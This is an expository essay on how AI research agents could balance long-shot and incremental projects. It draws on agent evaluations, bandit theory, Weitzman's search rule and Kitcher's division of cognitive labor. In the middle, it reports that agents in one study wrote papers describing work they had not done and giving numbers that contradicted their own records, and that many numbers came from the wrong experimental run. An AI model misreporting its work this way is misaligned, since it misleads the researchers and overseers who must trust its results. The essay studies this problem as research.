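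Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw their evidence in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* from two "shadow evaluations" they ran. In each, an agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper grade the agent's answer as if they were reviewing for a conference. The agent cannot look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

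One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data differs too much from a model's usual data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, including a one-day extension, along with GPU time, internet access and $3,000 of credit for model use.

The agent completed the engineering, though the researchers had to fix one software bug for it. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors found its first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the final papers made little progress on either question, and the authors scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

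The agent's main problem was committing too early to weak approaches. In the personas project, it planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, it tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". An AI reviewer kept rejecting the agent's drafts, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

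Weak early tests are especially damaging to long shots. The agent started with its most ambitious ideas and rejected them after experiments on small or artificial datasets. Suppose an idea has a 5% chance of being right, and a quick experiment would support it only 30% of the time if it is right and never if it is wrong. A failed experiment should lower the chance from 5% to about 3.6%. If the idea was worth pursuing before, it probably still is, but an agent that gives up after one failure will discard 70% of its correct ideas.

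Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This agent made better use of real data but had similar problems. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying different hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agent also had to submit a paper, so it could not simply report that it had no answer. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for their views on whether AI will soon rapidly improve itself, which could have influenced the study. More importantly for this argument, the agent did not attempt any incremental questions under the same conditions, so its failure on open-ended questions does not show that it would have done well on easier ones.

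A larger, more recent test suggests that staying close to existing work is not enough. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 existing papers on subjects such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. A scientist behind each paper chose the direction of the follow-up and set the conditions for success, which the agents could read in advance. The agents had no time limit.

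None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an honesty check. Most often, the paper described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's records. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers. The standard was strict, since missing one condition meant failure, and an AI judge did the grading. But the tasks were incremental, since they were follow-ups to existing papers in directions that experts had chosen. About half had no single number to improve, and the agent had to decide what experiment would answer the question. The results support giving agents problems with quick, reliable scores more than giving them incremental work in general.

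Agents may still benefit from having many earlier papers to draw on. In *Following the Crowd*, Zampa (2026) studied economics papers from a University of Zurich project in which agents write policy studies. A language model compares these studies in pairs, with each other and with articles from leading journals. Zampa used 1.67 million economics abstracts to measure how crowded the literature was around each paper.

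Among 928 papers by agents, a one-standard-deviation increase in crowding was associated with a 45-point increase in Elo, a rating system from chess (95% confidence interval 7 to 83). A 45-point lead gives a 56% chance of winning, rather than 50%. Among 41 human papers, the increase was only 11 points, and the confidence interval included zero.

This result fits with signs that agents' proposals tend to be weak when they resemble no human paper, but it is not strong evidence. With so few human papers, the 45-point Elo difference between the two groups could be chance, although the difference is clearer on a second, more cautious rating. The AI judge may also rate familiar subjects higher, whoever writes about them. The difference is also small compared with the 480-point gap between the average human paper and the average agent paper.

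### Three hundred hours of reading

Even if agents become much better researchers, someone still has to decide which of their results to trust. If agents write 100 reports and an expert needs three hours to check each one, the checking takes 300 hours, or seven and a half 40-hour weeks, no matter how much the reports cost to produce.

Jaffe and Sherburn use a rate of $119 an hour for an expert, so the 300 hours of reading cost $35,700. If each of the 100 reports also takes $282 of computing, their average for the best model, the total is $63,900. Free computing would cut that total by 44%, but the expert would still have to read for 300 hours.

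Long shots use an expert's checking time less efficiently. Suppose the expert takes three hours to check each report. If 50 of 100 incremental reports are sound, the expert spends six hours per sound result. If only five of 100 long shots succeed, the expert spends 60 hours per success, so a successful long shot has to be worth ten times as much as a successful incremental project to justify the same reading time. Many would be, but an unfamiliar result will often take more than three hours to check, because the expert has less to compare it with.

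In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) show why checking is slow. They traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of the *Into the Unknown* papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did appear in the files, but they belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run from the one in the paper. A program that only searches the files for each number would accept 87–95% of these errors. To catch them, a reader has to work out which run produced the number.

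Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that does some of this work. Of the 85 claims it certified, 78 were traceable to the right source. But it certified only 23% of the claims it examined, and most of the rest were also traceable. In a paper with 40 numerical claims, it would certify about nine and leave 31 for a person to check. AI judges can read everything, but their standards vary. When the researchers had a second AI judge grade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as the first.

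### When a computer can check the result

The best reply to the reading-time argument is that some fields can check results automatically. Suppose a program rejects 90 of the 95 failed long shots and never rejects a sound one. The expert then reads only ten reports, which takes 30 hours and turns up five sound results. That is six hours per sound result, the same as for the incremental projects.

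In mathematics and theoretical computer science, machine-checked proof can work even better, because Lean checks an unfamiliar proof as reliably as a routine one. Engineers can use similar methods for software and chips when they can state exactly what the system should do. In these areas, agents no longer have good reason to avoid long shots because the results would be hard to verify.

Most sciences have no exact check of whether a result is correct. In biology and medicine, the evidence comes from cells, animals and patients. An economist has to judge whether the comparison behind an estimate is fair, and a materials scientist has to know whether a simulation matches the real material. Machine learning has exact scores, but researchers need further experiments to learn whether an improvement holds for larger models or different data.

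Even projects in the same collection can differ in how they can be checked. One *Into the Unknown* project is to find a version of a quantum algorithm that needs fewer resources as problems grow, and a proof could settle much of that. Another is to find out whether a pattern in how people judge colour differences follows the separate channels of the eye's cone cells. No proof can answer that, because it depends on how people see. A laboratory with 300 expert hours for questions that a proof can't settle can check about 100 reports, and every long shot it adds displaces at least one incremental result.

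## The case for deciding the split as results come in

An agent can fix its share of long shots in advance, for example by reserving every k-th experiment for a new mechanism or by taking small steps with a rare long shot. Some researchers think any fixed share is a mistake, because the best next project depends on what the agent has found so far, how much of its budget is left, and whether a second success would add anything to the first. The findings and the remaining budget change with every attempt, so these researchers think the agent should choose one attempt, or a small batch, and choose again when the results arrive. Statisticians and economists have studied such choices since at least the 1950s, and they know the best possible policy for some versions of the problem.

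### Ten attempts at two kinds of project

Suppose an agent can work on safe projects or long shots, and each attempt takes one unit of effort. A safe project has a 0.9 chance of producing a result worth 4, and otherwise produces nothing. A long shot has a 0.03 chance of producing a result worth 100, and otherwise produces nothing. The numbers are invented, and for now each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others.

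With a single attempt, the safe project is better because its average payoff after costs is 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6, compared with 0.03 × 100 − 1 = 2.0 for the long shot. With ten attempts, the better choice depends on how the results combine. If the payoffs add up, ten safe projects bring in 36 on average before costs, and ten long shots bring in 30. If only the best result counts, the ten safe projects are worth about 4 before costs, because at least one will almost certainly succeed and further successes add nothing. The ten long shots are then worth about 26, because the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%.

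| | Safe projects | Long shots |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, after costs | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Ten attempts, payoffs added up, before costs | 36 | 30 |
| Ten attempts, best result only, before costs | 4 | 26 |

Best-result value is the value of the single best outcome in a set of attempts. It suits a laboratory that needs one design for its next product and will discard the rest. Adding up the value of every result makes more sense for work like Karpathy's loop, where the agent found 20 improvements and could use them all together. Much research falls between these two cases. In the example, long shots remain the better choice for ten attempts unless results other than the best keep at least 79% of their value.

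Even when only the best result counts, the ideal set of ten projects is nine long shots and one safe project. This set is worth 26.7, slightly more than ten long shots, because the safe project provides a result to fall back on if the long shots fail. Replacing a second long shot with a safe project lowers the value to 24.7. The best share of long shots is therefore zero with one attempt and 90% with ten, although the projects and their odds are the same.

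### Bandits and the Gittins index

In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs and learns about an option only by trying it. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* includes research among the applications, where the question is how to divide one's time among favourite open problems.

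The usual goal is to maximise total payoff, with later payoffs counting for less: a payoff t steps away is multiplied by βᵗ, where β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Comparing every possible sequence of choices to find the best plan soon becomes impractical. In the 1970s the mathematician John Gittins proved that one can find the best plan by calculating a number for each option, using only facts about that option, and always working on the option with the highest number.

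This number, the Gittins index, is the best rate of return that an option offers to someone who can stop at any time. The rate of return for a stopping rule is the expected discounted payoff before stopping divided by the expected discounted time before stopping, and the index is the highest rate that any stopping rule can achieve. It is also the fixed payment per step that would make a person indifferent between taking the payment forever and working on the option for at least one more step.

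If the agent in the example already knows the odds, it has nothing to learn. Each project's index is then its average net payoff, which is 2.6 for a safe project and 2.0 for a long shot. When the total value is the sum of the payoffs, the agent should choose safe projects every time.

Uncertainty about the odds changes this. Suppose all the long shots rest on one idea, which has a 30% chance of being right. If it is right, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and if it is wrong, every attempt fails. The first attempt still has a 3% chance of success. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, the long shot's index is about 3.5, so the agent should start with it. Each failure makes the idea less likely to be right and lowers the index. After four failures the index falls to about 2.5, and the agent should switch to safe projects for good. If an attempt succeeds before then, the agent knows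 the idea is right and should keep trying long shots, since each further attempt is worth 9 on average after costs.

The agent starts with only long shots, and the first few results determine whether it ends with all long shots or none, so no fixed ratio could reproduce this policy.

Weber gives a similar example with two drugs, one tried only a handful of times and the other more than ten times. The less-tested drug's success rate looks a few percentage points lower, but its index is slightly higher (0.5163 against 0.5156) because doctors have more to learn from trying it. The next patient should therefore get the less-tested drug.

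Gittins's theorem requires that the options be independent, that an option stay unchanged while nobody works on it, and that the person work on one option at a time. It also assumes that the discount factor and the initial beliefs about each option are known. Research violates most of these conditions, because a technique from one project often helps another, a rival may publish first, and laboratories run many agents in parallel. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, call the optimality theorem fragile, but give examples, from managing queues to tuning expensive experiments, where policies based on the index perform very well even though nobody can prove them optimal.

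### Weitzman's rule

The calculation is different when value depends only on the best result. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) opens with a research department that wants a cheaper way to make a product. It can develop two processes but will use only one. The first costs 15 to develop and is equally likely to save 55 or 100. The second costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing.

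The department should start with the second process, even though the first costs less, has a higher average payoff and varies less. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, work through a version without interest or delays, in which starting with the second process is worth 78 on average and starting with the first is worth 75. If the department started with the first, it would go on to develop the second whatever the first turned out to save, so it would always pay for both. Starting with the second lets it skip the first whenever the second succeeds, which saves 15 in a fifth of cases.

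Weitzman found a rule that gives the best order for any number of options. Let X be an option's uncertain payoff. Its index s is the number that solves

cost = E[max(X − s, 0)],

where E stands for the average over all possible outcomes. The right-hand side is the average improvement from trying the option when one already has a result worth s. If the best result so far is worth less than s, the option is worth trying. The rule is to try the option with the highest index first, then the next highest, and to stop once the best result in hand exceeds every remaining index.

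For a project that pays R with probability p and otherwise nothing, the solution is s = R − cost/p if the average payoff at least covers the cost. (If it doesn't, the index is the average payoff minus the cost, which is negative.) The safe project's index is 4 − 1/0.9, or about 2.9, and the long shot's is 100 − 1/0.03, or about 66.7, so the agent should try the long shot first. The index also equals the average payoff, after costs, of searching an unlimited supply of identical projects. Trying long shots until one succeeds would take about 33 attempts on average, leaving 66.7 of the 100 after costs.

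If the agent has just one project of each kind, the order matters very little. Starting with the long shot is worth 4.52 and starting with the safe project 4.49, because the only advantage of starting with the long shot is that the agent can skip the safe project in the 3% of cases where the long shot works. Trying the long shot at all matters much more. Even when the agent already has a result worth 4, an attempt at 100 adds 0.03 × 96 − 1 = 1.88 on average.

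An agent that looked only one step ahead would start with the safe project, since 2.6 is more than 2.0. The loss from this mistake is small in the example, but Scully and Terenin note that in other cases it can be arbitrarily large.

The index depends only on outcomes better than s. The agent should therefore try a long shot at the same point whether failure would leave behind nothing or a dataset worth 2. A wider spread at the top raises the index, even if the average payoff stays the same. Weitzman concluded that projects with a low chance of a high payoff should be prime candidates for early investigation.

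Weitzman stated the assumptions behind this conclusion. The payoffs must be independent, and the searcher must know each option's odds and cost, try one option at a time and be able to go back to any earlier result. The number of attempts must also be unlimited. When the agent has only one attempt, the index still ranks the long shot first, even though the safe project is better. With at most ten attempts, the best policy is to try up to nine long shots and use the last attempt on a safe project if they have all failed. This policy is worth about 18 after costs. Deadlines and small budgets therefore favour safer projects, especially near the end.

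Later researchers have worked out what happens when some of the other assumptions fail:

- **Projects with a cheap first stage.** Beyhaghi and Cai report that a version of the rule stays optimal when the searcher can examine an option in stages and drop it partway. Suppose a pilot costs 0.2 and the rest of the attempt 0.8, and the pilot passes every long shot that would succeed but only a fifth of the others. The long shot's index then rises from 66.7 to about 87.
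- **Projects that open up other projects.** In *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* (2020), some options become available only after the searcher has tried an earlier one. An index rule still gives the best policy if the options branch like a tree. If several different projects could each open up the same later one, even a roughly optimal policy is computationally out of reach in general.
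- **Payoffs that add up.** Olszewski and Weber, in *A More General Pandora Rule?*, point out that Weitzman's rule does not cover cases where the payoff depends on all the prizes instead of only the best one.

Weitzman also discusses research that produces benefits before the search is over. A cheap, low-risk project may then be the right place to start, even if something better will probably replace it, because it provides modest benefits in the meantime. A laboratory could reasonably have its agents make a few quick improvements to a product before starting on its successor.

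### Searching for the largest single reward

Weitzman's searcher knows the odds in advance, but agents usually have to learn them. Standard bandit methods learn which option has the highest average reward, which may not be the one with the best chance of an exceptional result. *Extreme bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2014) studies how to find the largest single reward instead. One motivation is detecting break-ins on computer networks, where a compromised machine's traffic may look ordinary on average but occasionally surge.

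In a heavy-tailed model of rewards, the chance that a reward exceeds a large value x is roughly Cx^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail, so very large rewards are more common. The expected largest reward in n attempts grows in proportion to n^(1/α). Doubling it takes four times as many attempts if α is 2, and sixteen times as many if α is 4. With enough attempts, the source with the heaviest tail can therefore be expected to give the largest reward, even if its average is low.

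Carpentier and Valko's method first samples every source a minimum number of times and estimates the tail of each source's distribution of results. It then estimates, optimistically, the best result each source would produce if it received all n attempts. It gives the next attempt to the source with the highest estimate, then repeats the process. As n grows, the gap between this method's reward and that of always choosing the best source becomes negligible compared with the reward.

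The guarantee requires all the tails to have roughly the assumed shape. It also requires a lower limit on how quickly they settle into that shape, which cannot be learned from the data. Later methods assume less. *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (2022) compares the options' tails in pairs and makes only minimal assumptions about them. But learning about the rare outcomes of any source takes many samples, which is reasonable for network traffic but much less so for research projects that each take days.

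A simpler approach is to ignore ordinary successes. *Max K-armed bandit* (2017) shows that, under similar assumptions about the tails, counting only rewards above a high enough threshold reduces the search for the largest reward to an ordinary bandit problem. In the example, a laboratory could count only results worth more than 10. Safe projects would then score nothing and long shots would average 3 per attempt, so a standard bandit method would eventually settle on long shots. Developers can also apply the idea in training by rewarding a model for the best of several tries.

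### When the odds are wrong or attempts fail together

All these calculations depend on the 3% chance of success, and people may not be able to estimate such a chance before the work is done. Small errors in the estimate matter when the chance is so low.

| Chance of success | One attempt, after costs | Ten attempts, added up | Ten attempts, best only | Weitzman's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot, 0.3% | −0.7 | 3 | 3.0 | −0.7 |
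| Long shot, 1% | 0 | 10 | 9.6 | 0 |
| Long shot, 3% | 2.0 | 30 | 26.3 | 66.7 |
| Long shot, 6% | 5.0 | 60 | 46.1 | 83.3 |
| Safe project, 90% | 2.6 | 36 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

If the true chance is 6%, long shots are better than safe projects on every measure. If it is 0.3%, they are worse on every measure and not worth their cost. At 1%, ten long shots have a better expected best result than ten safe projects, but it falls slightly short of the cost of 10. Weitzman's rule starts putting long shots first when their chance is only slightly above 1%. An agent that overestimates its chances by a factor of three will therefore put long shots first when they are barely worth trying.

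When an agent overestimates a long shot's chance of success, results correct the mistake slowly. Ten failures in a row happen 74% of the time if the true chance is 3% and 97% of the time if it is 0.3%, so they hardly help to tell the two apart. It takes about 110 straight failures before they are 20 times as likely at 0.3% as at 3%, and by then the agent has spent all those attempts on long shots that were never worth trying. This is a serious weakness in the case for deciding as results come in. That approach works best when an attempt produces partial results, such as a rising score or a proof of a special case, and worst when the agent learns only that it has failed.

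Attempts that fail together cause a different problem. In the earlier example, ten long shots rest on a single idea with a 30% chance of being right. Each still has a 3% chance of success, and their payoffs still add up to 30 on average. But the chance of at least one success falls from 26% to just under 20%, so the expected best result falls from 26.3 to 19.5. In the extreme case, where all ten succeed or all ten fail, the best result is worth only 3 on average, and the safe projects do better.

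The right time to give up changes too. With independent long shots and a known 3% chance, a failure says nothing about the next attempt, and Weitzman's rule never turns to the safe project while any long shots remain. When they share an idea, each failure lowers the chance for the rest. After 13 failures the next attempt has less than a 1% chance of success, so it no longer covers its cost, and the agent should switch. (The earlier limit of four failures applied when payoffs added up and future payoffs were discounted. The agent was then giving up a steady income from safe projects.)

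In more complicated cases, an agent can recalculate every index after each result, as *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) proposes. Beyhaghi and Cai report that this kind of rule comes within a constant factor of the best fixed order when the goal is to minimise total cost. No efficient method can guarantee a constant factor when the goal is to maximise value.

### PrimeScientist

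Yu and colleagues built PrimeScientist, released in September 2026, to make such decisions during actual research. It uses two language-model agents. One, the reflector, writes research plans, and the other writes code, runs experiments and analyses the results.

The plans form a tree. Each contains a research question or proposed change and a strategy for pursuing it. After an attempt, the reflector reads the results and can add up to three new plans beneath the one just tested. It is instructed to make these fundamentally different bets rather than small variations. Earlier plans stay in the tree unless the system prunes them, so the search can return to another branch, which a keep-or-revert loop doesn't allow.

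Both agents share a budget of tokens, 1.5 million per task in the main tests, so using more tokens to think of better plans leaves fewer for testing them. At each step the system either tests a plan or develops new ones from a plan it has already tested.

The system picks a branch at random, but gives better branches a higher chance. The weight of a tested branch is Q^a, where Q is its average score and the exponent a is 1 divided by the fraction of the budget left, up to a maximum of 10. Suppose two branches have average scores of 0.8 and 0.6. The chance of choosing the better one rises as the budget runs out:

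| Budget left | Exponent | Chance of choosing the better branch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 57% |
| 50% | 2 | 64% |
| 25% | 4 | 76% |
| 10% or less | 10 | 95% |

A discovery can guide only the attempts that come after it, so an early one can guide many more than a late one. Weitzman's remarks on deadlines support the same reasoning.

The details are less favourable to long shots. Yu and colleagues judge a search by its best score, but the selection rule ranks branches by their average score. In the running example, safe projects average 3.6 per attempt before costs and long shots 3.0. If the system used these true averages, it would choose safe projects 55% of the time at the start and 86% near the end. When only the best result counts, the agent should try long shots until its last attempt. PrimeScientist also drops a plan that scores more than 0.05 below its parent branch's average, so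 it will often abandon a long shot after one failed test.

The main comparison is with autoresearch, Karpathy's keep-or-revert loop. On FIRE-Bench, a set of 12 tasks in which agents try to rediscover published findings about AI, PrimeScientist averaged 0.774, compared with 0.702 for autoresearch. It used 13.3 attempts per task, compared with 27 for autoresearch. Much of the score difference comes from one task, on whether language models favour certain positions in multiple-choice questions. Without that task, the averages are 0.753 and 0.727.

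Yu and colleagues also compared ways of choosing plans while keeping the rest of the system the same. On eight tasks, the budget-based rule averaged 0.598, compared with 0.563 for always choosing the best branch, 0.551 for UCT (a standard method that adds a bonus for branches with few attempts) and 0.546 for choosing at random. In another test with a smaller model, the budget-based rule scored 0.537. That test also included fixed exponents, where 0 means choosing at random and higher values favor better branches more strongly. Exponents of 0, 3 and 10 scored 0.502, 0.452 and 0.507. It is odd that a moderate preference for better branches did worse than both no preference and a strong one, but this may well be noise because each fixed exponent had only two searches.

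Most of the main results come from one search per task, and where Yu and colleagues repeated the searches, PrimeScientist's advantage in score almost disappeared. PrimeScientist averaged 0.4363 and autoresearch 0.4359 over three searches on each of six programming tasks from a collection called AutoLab.

The reduction in attempts held up better, at 21.6 for PrimeScientist against 28.4 for autoresearch. But the two systems had the same token budget, and in one breakdown PrimeScientist used 38% of its tokens on planning. Making fewer attempts is useful when each one needs expensive experiments, but much less so when tokens are the main cost. Planning can also use up too much of a small budget. On one database task with 250,000 tokens, PrimeScientist scored 0.42 and autoresearch scored 0.52. With a million tokens, PrimeScientist scored 0.57 and autoresearch scored 0.54.

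All the tasks have automatic scores, and a typical AutoLab search finished in about half an hour. The experiments are therefore decent evidence that an agent can get similar results from fewer attempts by choosing among its plans. They don't test whether the same rule would find a rare, very valuable result.

### Managing ideas instead of code

*AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on maintaining a variety of ideas. Its system, the Agentic Idea Manager, is also designed to find the best single result within a fixed budget. It groups ideas into clusters, each representing a broad research direction, and ranks both the clusters and the untested ideas within them. For each attempt, a language model decides whether to explore or exploit, first among clusters and then among ideas. The system can therefore try an unlikely idea in a promising direction, or the most promising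 idea in a neglected one.

The system also decides how many attempts to run at once. A large batch covers more ideas, while several small batches let the agent learn between rounds. Another component checks that the code tests the intended idea, because a bad implementation could make the agent abandon a good direction.

Choi and colleagues tested the system on ten AutoLab tasks, running each task three times. It averaged 67.0 on five tasks that involve making software faster, against 65.4 for the strongest rival. On five longer tasks in model development and GPU programming, it averaged 55.8 against 50.9. They also tested versions with parts removed on one task, where the full system scored 90.5. Replacing the flexible batches with five rounds of five attempts lowered the score by 2.4 points, and removing the explicit choice between exploring and exploiting lowered it by 1.3. Both drops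 support adapting as results arrive, but they are small and come from a single task.

On another task, choosing training data to teach a language model to follow instructions, the idea manager did much worse than a rival that repeatedly modified its best program. It scored 61.8, while the rival scored 82.7. Choi and colleagues suspect that success there depended mostly on refining one recipe, so time spent on other approaches was largely wasted.

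How many directions an agent should try depends on how many are good. Suppose it has 100 possible directions and doesn't know which are good. If only 5 are, it has to try 37 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one. If 50 are, it needs to try only 4 and can spend the rest of its budget on refinement. An agent seldom knows at the start how many are good, but its early results offer some evidence. If the first four directions all fail, probably fewer than half are good.

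## The case for spreading agents across different projects

If copies of an agent have the same information and use the same rule to pick the best next project, they will all pick the same one, and a laboratory could end up with a hundred agents working on it. Some researchers therefore care less about how much risk each agent accepts than about which projects the agents cover as a group. A project with a 10% chance of success may be a poor choice for an agent working alone, but a good choice for one of a hundred agents if the rest work on something safer.

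Suppose ten copies of an agent all work on a problem with a 0.5 chance of being solved, and the copies are so alike that either all of them solve it or none does. The tenth copy then adds nothing, so if it moves to an unrelated problem with a 0.1 chance of being solved, the chance for the first problem stays at 0.5 and the chance of at least one solution rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. But the copy that moves lowers its own chance of success from 0.5 to 0.1, so a developer who scored each agent on its own success rate would be training it to stay on the first problem.

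The gain from spreading out depends on how alike the copies are. If each copy had an independent 50% chance of solving the first problem, ten copies would solve it 99.9% of the time. Moving one copy to another problem would slightly lower the chance of solving at least one problem, to 99.8%, but the group would still solve more problems on average.

### Kitcher's chemists

Philosophers studied this problem in human scientists long before research agents existed. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, considers chemists in the 1780s choosing between Lavoisier's new chemistry and the phlogiston theory, which held that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. He imagines that the evidence favours phlogiston by 51 to 49 until noon one day, when a single experiment reverses the figures. If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, the field would switch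 theories that afternoon. Each chemist would be acting reasonably, but nobody would be working on a theory that still had almost an even chance of being right.

His main example is a group of chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray images or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that the X-ray method gives any one chemist a better chance. In one version, the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the highest chance the method could ever reach and k measures how quickly extra people bring it there. Kitcher assumes that at most one of the methods can work, so the group's chance of success is the sum of the two. With N people, the best number to put on the more promising method is

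n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k,

and the group should divide whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN.

If there are ten chemists, p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.1 and k = 0.5, seven should use the first method and three the second. This gives a 56% chance of success, compared with 50% if all ten use the first. If k is only 0.1, all ten should use the first method, because moving any of them to the second would lower the first method's chance of success by more than it would raise the second's.

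Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. If each method needs the entire workforce to reach its full potential, everyone should work on the better one. For example, a laboratory that can afford only one full-scale training run should not split the money between two runs it can't finish.

### Prizes and priority

Selfish scientists can divide their work better than high-minded ones. Suppose the agents in the ten-copy example are people, each problem carries the same prize, and everyone working on a solved problem is equally likely to win it. If all ten work on the first problem, each has a 5% chance of winning. Someone working alone on the second would have a 10% chance, so one person switches. A second person would have a 5% chance by switching and 5.6% by staying, so the group settles at nine and one. In general, Kitcher finds that prize-seekers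 tend to split in proportion to each method's chance of success. If those chances are p₁ and p₂, about p₁N/(p₁ + p₂) of N people choose the first method.

This works only if one person can make a difference. In the chemists' example with k = 0.5, a chemist who left alone would have a 3.9% chance of the prize instead of 5.0%, so all ten would stay, even though the best split is seven and three. For methods that need a critical mass, Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can help by moving all their students at once. An operator can do the same with a batch of agents.

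Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, applies this reasoning to the custom of giving nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He treats the custom as a way to allocate effort among research programmes and argues that it suits cases where a second success adds little benefit. A latecomer to a crowded problem will probably get no credit, and so has a reason to work on something else.

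But a second result can be valuable if the first is wrong. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that the defence of the priority rule assumes findings will replicate, while the rule discourages scientists from checking whether they do. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2020) adds that credit depends on how news spreads through a community, which can put some scientists at a disadvantage whatever the value of their work.

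An operator can assign copies of an agent to projects directly, so it doesn't need prizes. If it trains agents with a score that rewards only the first to solve a problem, the replication objection applies to them too. The system in *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) avoids this by letting proposals to replicate or refute a result compete for computing time like any others, and by recording negative results as contributions.

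### How long to disagree

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied scientists who choose repeatedly between two methods and learn from one another's results. He worried that a whole field can abandon a good idea after a few unlucky results. Medical researchers, for example, largely dropped the hypothesis that bacteria cause stomach ulcers and took decades to return to it.

For example, suppose researchers run 20 trials of a new method and drop it if fewer than half succeed. They can pool the results, or split into two groups that run ten trials each and don't see each other's results until both have decided whether to continue.

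| | Pool all 20 trials | Two separate groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Method works 60% of the time, but everyone drops it | 13% | 3% |
| Method works 40% of the time, but someone keeps it | 24% | 60% |

Separated agents are much less likely to all abandon a good method, but there is a much greater chance that at least one continues with a bad one. Zollman therefore wanted diversity to last "long enough so that individuals do not discard theories too quickly" but not so long that people fail to agree on the better option (quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*). A community can maintain diversity by limiting what its members learn from each other or by having them start with extreme beliefs, but doing both makes the disagreement last too long.

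*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that the benefit of fewer connections between scientists in Zollman's models appeared mainly when the problem was hard to learn about, and was not robust to changes in the parameters. Wu and O'Connor warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (2023) that ways of creating diversity can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. Zollman's models, like Kitcher's, also give scientists a fixed list of options, so they cannot show how a community comes up with a new one.

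Some direct evidence suggests that agents explore less when results are shared too early. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week study in which agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and chat rooms. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader instead of trying other approaches. To avoid this, an operator could share the technical details of failed attempts but withhold the rankings for a while.

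### Why copies crowd together

Human researchers who read the same papers still differ in training, memory and taste, whereas copies of one model have the same weights. If the copies also have the same instructions and read the same papers, they rank projects in much the same order. When each picks its favourite, even a slight preference can lead most of them to choose the same project. Using several models may help less than hoped, because language-model agents start out alike even across model families, according to research that Asaria and colleagues cite.

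Copies of a model also tend to fail on the same problems. If one copy doesn't know a technique that a problem requires, most of the others won't know it either. A copy that reviews another's work may miss the same errors. Maier reports that many of the 936 agents shared blind spots because they ran on the same model families.

Crowding agents onto one task wastes some of their effort, even when they are supposed to be working together. In *Import AI 475*, Clark (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that using ten times as many agents on a task is worth only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. Ord thinks large groups are still useful for finishing quickly. When speed matters less, the estimate is a reason to give some of the agents a different task.

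### Choosing projects by lottery

*Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) reports an experiment in which Fantl's group, Averroes Labs, let 120 agents each choose an AI safety project. Their choices were as crowded as an even split over about 60 projects. When the same agents used a weighted random draw, that figure rose to about 890.

Since 120 agents can't cover 890 projects, these figures are easier to understand as the chance that two given agents choose the same project. If agents choose at random from 60 equally likely projects, that chance is 1 in 60, and 120 agents will cover about 52 projects. With 890 projects, the chance is 1 in 890, and the agents will cover about 112. The draw therefore prevents most duplication, but it probably only doubles the number of projects under way.

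To draw a project, an agent divides its field into five to ten options and lists two or three example projects under each. It weights each option by how much promising work the examples suggest, then uses a real random number generator to pick one according to the weights, because language models are bad at choosing randomly by themselves. It repeats the process within that option until it reaches a single question that it could test with a first experiment. The agent should not lower the weight of options that seem crowded, because if every copy did that, they might all leave the same favourite for the same second choice.

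In the example with two problems, the weights could be proportional to their chances of 0.5 and 0.1. Each copy would then have a 1 in 6 chance of drawing the harder problem, and at least one of the ten would draw it 84% of the time. The chance of a solution would be about 0.54, nearly as good as the 0.55 an operator could guarantee by assigning the copies. On average, the draw divides the agents in the same proportions as Kitcher's prize-seekers, without any communication or prizes.

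Agents that listed their options and then took their favourite were not clearly more spread out than agents with no help. The draw sometimes sends an agent to a project it considers worse than its favourite, and Fantl says the group could not measure how much value is lost this way. The group thinks the trade is usually worth making in a field with many agents. Suppose an agent's favourite is worth 10 if nobody else does it and nothing otherwise, and there is a 70% chance that another copy of the agent has already taken it. The favourite is then worth 3 on average, so a project worth 4 that nobody else has taken is better. If the chance of a clash is only 20%, the favourite is worth 8 on average and the agent should keep it. The experiment shows that the draw reduces clashes, but not whether the resulting research is better.

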